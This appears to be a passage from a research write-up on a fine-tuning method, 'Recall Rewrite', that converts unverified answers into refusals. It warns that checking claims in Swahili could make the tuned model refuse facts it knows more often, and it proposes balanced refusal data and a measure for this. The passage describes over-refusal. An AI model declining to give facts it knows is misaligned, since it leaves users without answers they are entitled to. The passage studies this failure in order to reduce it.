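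Recall Rewrite could make the imbalance worse if a developer checked claims in Swahili. More claims would fail the check, so the teacher would turn more of the Swahili answers into refusals. The tuned model might then decline more often in Swahili, since in English the number of refusals in training strongly affected how often the model declined. A developer could limit this effect by using the same number of refusal examples in each language, and could measure it by counting how often the tuned model declines to give facts that the base model knew in Swahili.
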